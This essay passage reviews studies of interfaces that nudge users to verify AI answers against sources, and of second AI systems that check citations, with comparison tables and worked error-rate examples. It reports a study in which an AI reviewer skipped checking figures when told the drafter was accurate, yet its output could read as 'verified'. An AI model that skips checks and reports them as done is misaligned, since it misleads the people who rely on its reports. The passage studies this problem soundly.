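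The idea of showing the evidence before the answer came from watching five students use an ordinary version of the interface, which gave the answer straight away. They tended to read the answer first and then search the tables of evidence for something that matched it. One skipped checking when an answer agreed with what they expected. Seeing the evidence first could help students like these form a view before the answer influences them.

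Six food scientists then tried the new version. One searched the diagram for answers before ticking the box, as the designers had hoped. Another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The most useful discovery was an error in the database, found by tracing a claim back to its source. The database listed curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, as an ingredient of blueberries, but the original paper described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into the fruit. An answer that cited the database would have been wrong even though it matched its source.

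That scientist investigated because the claim seemed improbable, and a reader who knew less about blueberries might have accepted it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their design improves checking, because they had no comparison group and did not count errors. They also warn that people may come to rely on the summary, which a language model writes, just as they would have relied on the answer. Users can also tick a box without reading, as people often do with a website's terms and conditions.

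Forced checks might do more good if they were occasional. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a population of users who can solve a problem themselves, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify its answer. In this model, people learn how accurate the AI is only when they verify, because answers they don't check lead them to overestimate its accuracy. Someone who has stopped checking may therefore never find a reason to start again. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a check catches 80 per cent of errors, a person who makes 20 checks has about an 81 per cent chance of catching at least one error (1 − 0.92²⁰). A system could require a check on one answer in 50, for example, which would take little time and might correct an overly low estimate of p. Nobody seems to have tried this with a chatbot's citations.

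### How the designs compare

| Study and design | What changes | Did people inspect more? | Did they catch more errors? | Sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Liu, 2025: footer or sidebar | Source cards stay in view | More hovering, few clicks | Not measured | 394 | Some hovering may be accidental |
| He and Liu, 2026: aligned sidebar | Cards sit beside the text that cites them | More hovering, but less reading than with a collapsed list | Not measured | 372 | People had to cite sources; a model scored the essays |
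| Warren and colleagues: evidence in the same window | Documents open beside the verdict | 64% opened everything | Unknown; they accepted 36% of wrong verdicts | 208 | No group without evidence |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues: PaperTrail | The tool pairs claims with passages and shows omissions | No clear increase in clicks | Not measured | 26 | Slow prototype and little time |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues: simpler explanations | Checking takes less effort | Inferred from people's choices | Yes, in mazes | 731 | A maze needs no outside source |
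| Buçinca and co-authors: forced thinking | People must pause or think first | The design requires effort | Yes, but they also rejected more right answers | One study | People disliked the versions that worked best |
| Lee and colleagues: VArify | Evidence comes before the answer | Some did | Not measured | 6 | No comparison group |

The evidence on whether people catch errors is weakest for the designs closest to everyday AI search. The two studies in the table that found people caught more errors did not ask them to trace a claim to a web page. The best support for showing sources comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment with ordinary links, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers. Most people in that experiment never clicked, so it is reasonable to guess from the cost formula that putting the same evidence in view would help more of them. A direct test would give people the same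 wrong answers with either a link or a quotation and count how many they rejected.

Even a successful test might not show what happens afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) observes that researchers usually measure people's judgement while the help is still on the screen, and proposes testing people again later on new claims. A driver used to seeing the agency's words beside every answer might learn to look for them elsewhere, or might stop looking on websites that don't supply them.

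### Letting a second system check

A second AI system can spare the reader the work of checking by opening the cited page, comparing it with the answer and reporting whether they agree. This goes further than Rao and colleagues' link-testing tool, which checks only that a page exists.

*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models with web search on 100 references, half of them invalid. On average, the models judged 38 per cent of the references correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56 per cent by rejecting all 50 invalid references along with 88 per cent of the valid ones. These results were published in February 2026 and come from earlier models. Grok did far better in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, where it had the full text of the cited pages.

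Even newer checkers are less reliable on some errors than others. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested eight models on nine kinds of faulty citation and found that the models' mistakes were concentrated in the kinds that require understanding what a passage means. Extra reasoning before answering helped most with those. Such a checker might reliably notice a wrong date but miss the difference between closing a bridge and closing part of it.

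An imperfect checker can still save a reader a lot of work. Suppose HallOumi, the judge in Agnoli and colleagues' audit, checks 1,000 statements, of which 110 are unsupported. At the error rates found in that audit, it would pass 76.1 per cent of the 890 supported statements and 9.1 per cent of the unsupported ones.

| | Actually supported | Actually unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes it | 677 | 10 | 687 |
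| Checker flags it | 213 | 100 | 313 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The flags are more useful for choosing which statements to check than for deciding which to reject. Only about a third of the 313 flagged statements are unsupported, so a reader who rejected them all would lose 213 supported ones. A reader who instead opened the sources of all 313 would cover 100 of the 110 unsupported statements, with less than a third of the work of checking everything.

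*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that looks for false references, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that checking with a language model is useful in a narrow range of settings, mainly where false references are common or where a person reviews whatever the model flags. When false references are rare, most of the alarms are false. Language models also cost about a hundred times as much to run as simpler rule-based programs, although a single check still costs only cents.

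A checking system may also skip checks, as people do. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures, against companies' official filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the system drafting the briefs made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Lijo tested a single model, whose instructions spelled out the costs of checking and of errors, so other systems may behave differently. But a reader who saw only the word "verified" could not have known that most of the figures had gone unchecked.

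A second system restores the reader's access to the source if it returns the relevant passage, such as the agency's paragraph about the eastbound lane, with the date and a link. The reader then relies on the system only to find the passage, and can see at once if it has found the wrong one. If it returns only a green tick, the reader has to trust its reading of the source as well as the first system's. The tick can still be worth something if the checker has a good published record on similar claims.

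The tick is much weaker evidence if the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system is right 90 per cent of the time, and the checker passes 95 per cent of right answers. If the checker also passes 20 per cent of wrong answers, its approval raises the chance that an answer is right to about 98 per cent. If it passes 80 per cent of wrong answers because it tends to make the same mistakes, the chance rises only to about 91 per cent. Even an accurate checker will approve the bridge answer after comparing it with "Crack shuts bridge", because the mistake is in the newspaper.

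Some findings are hard to support with a quotation. A checker might report that it searched the agency's website and found no notice that the lane had reopened. No quotation can prove that, so the haulier has to trust the search or repeat it. If the checker listed the pages it opened and when, the haulier could at least see whether it had looked at this morning's notices.
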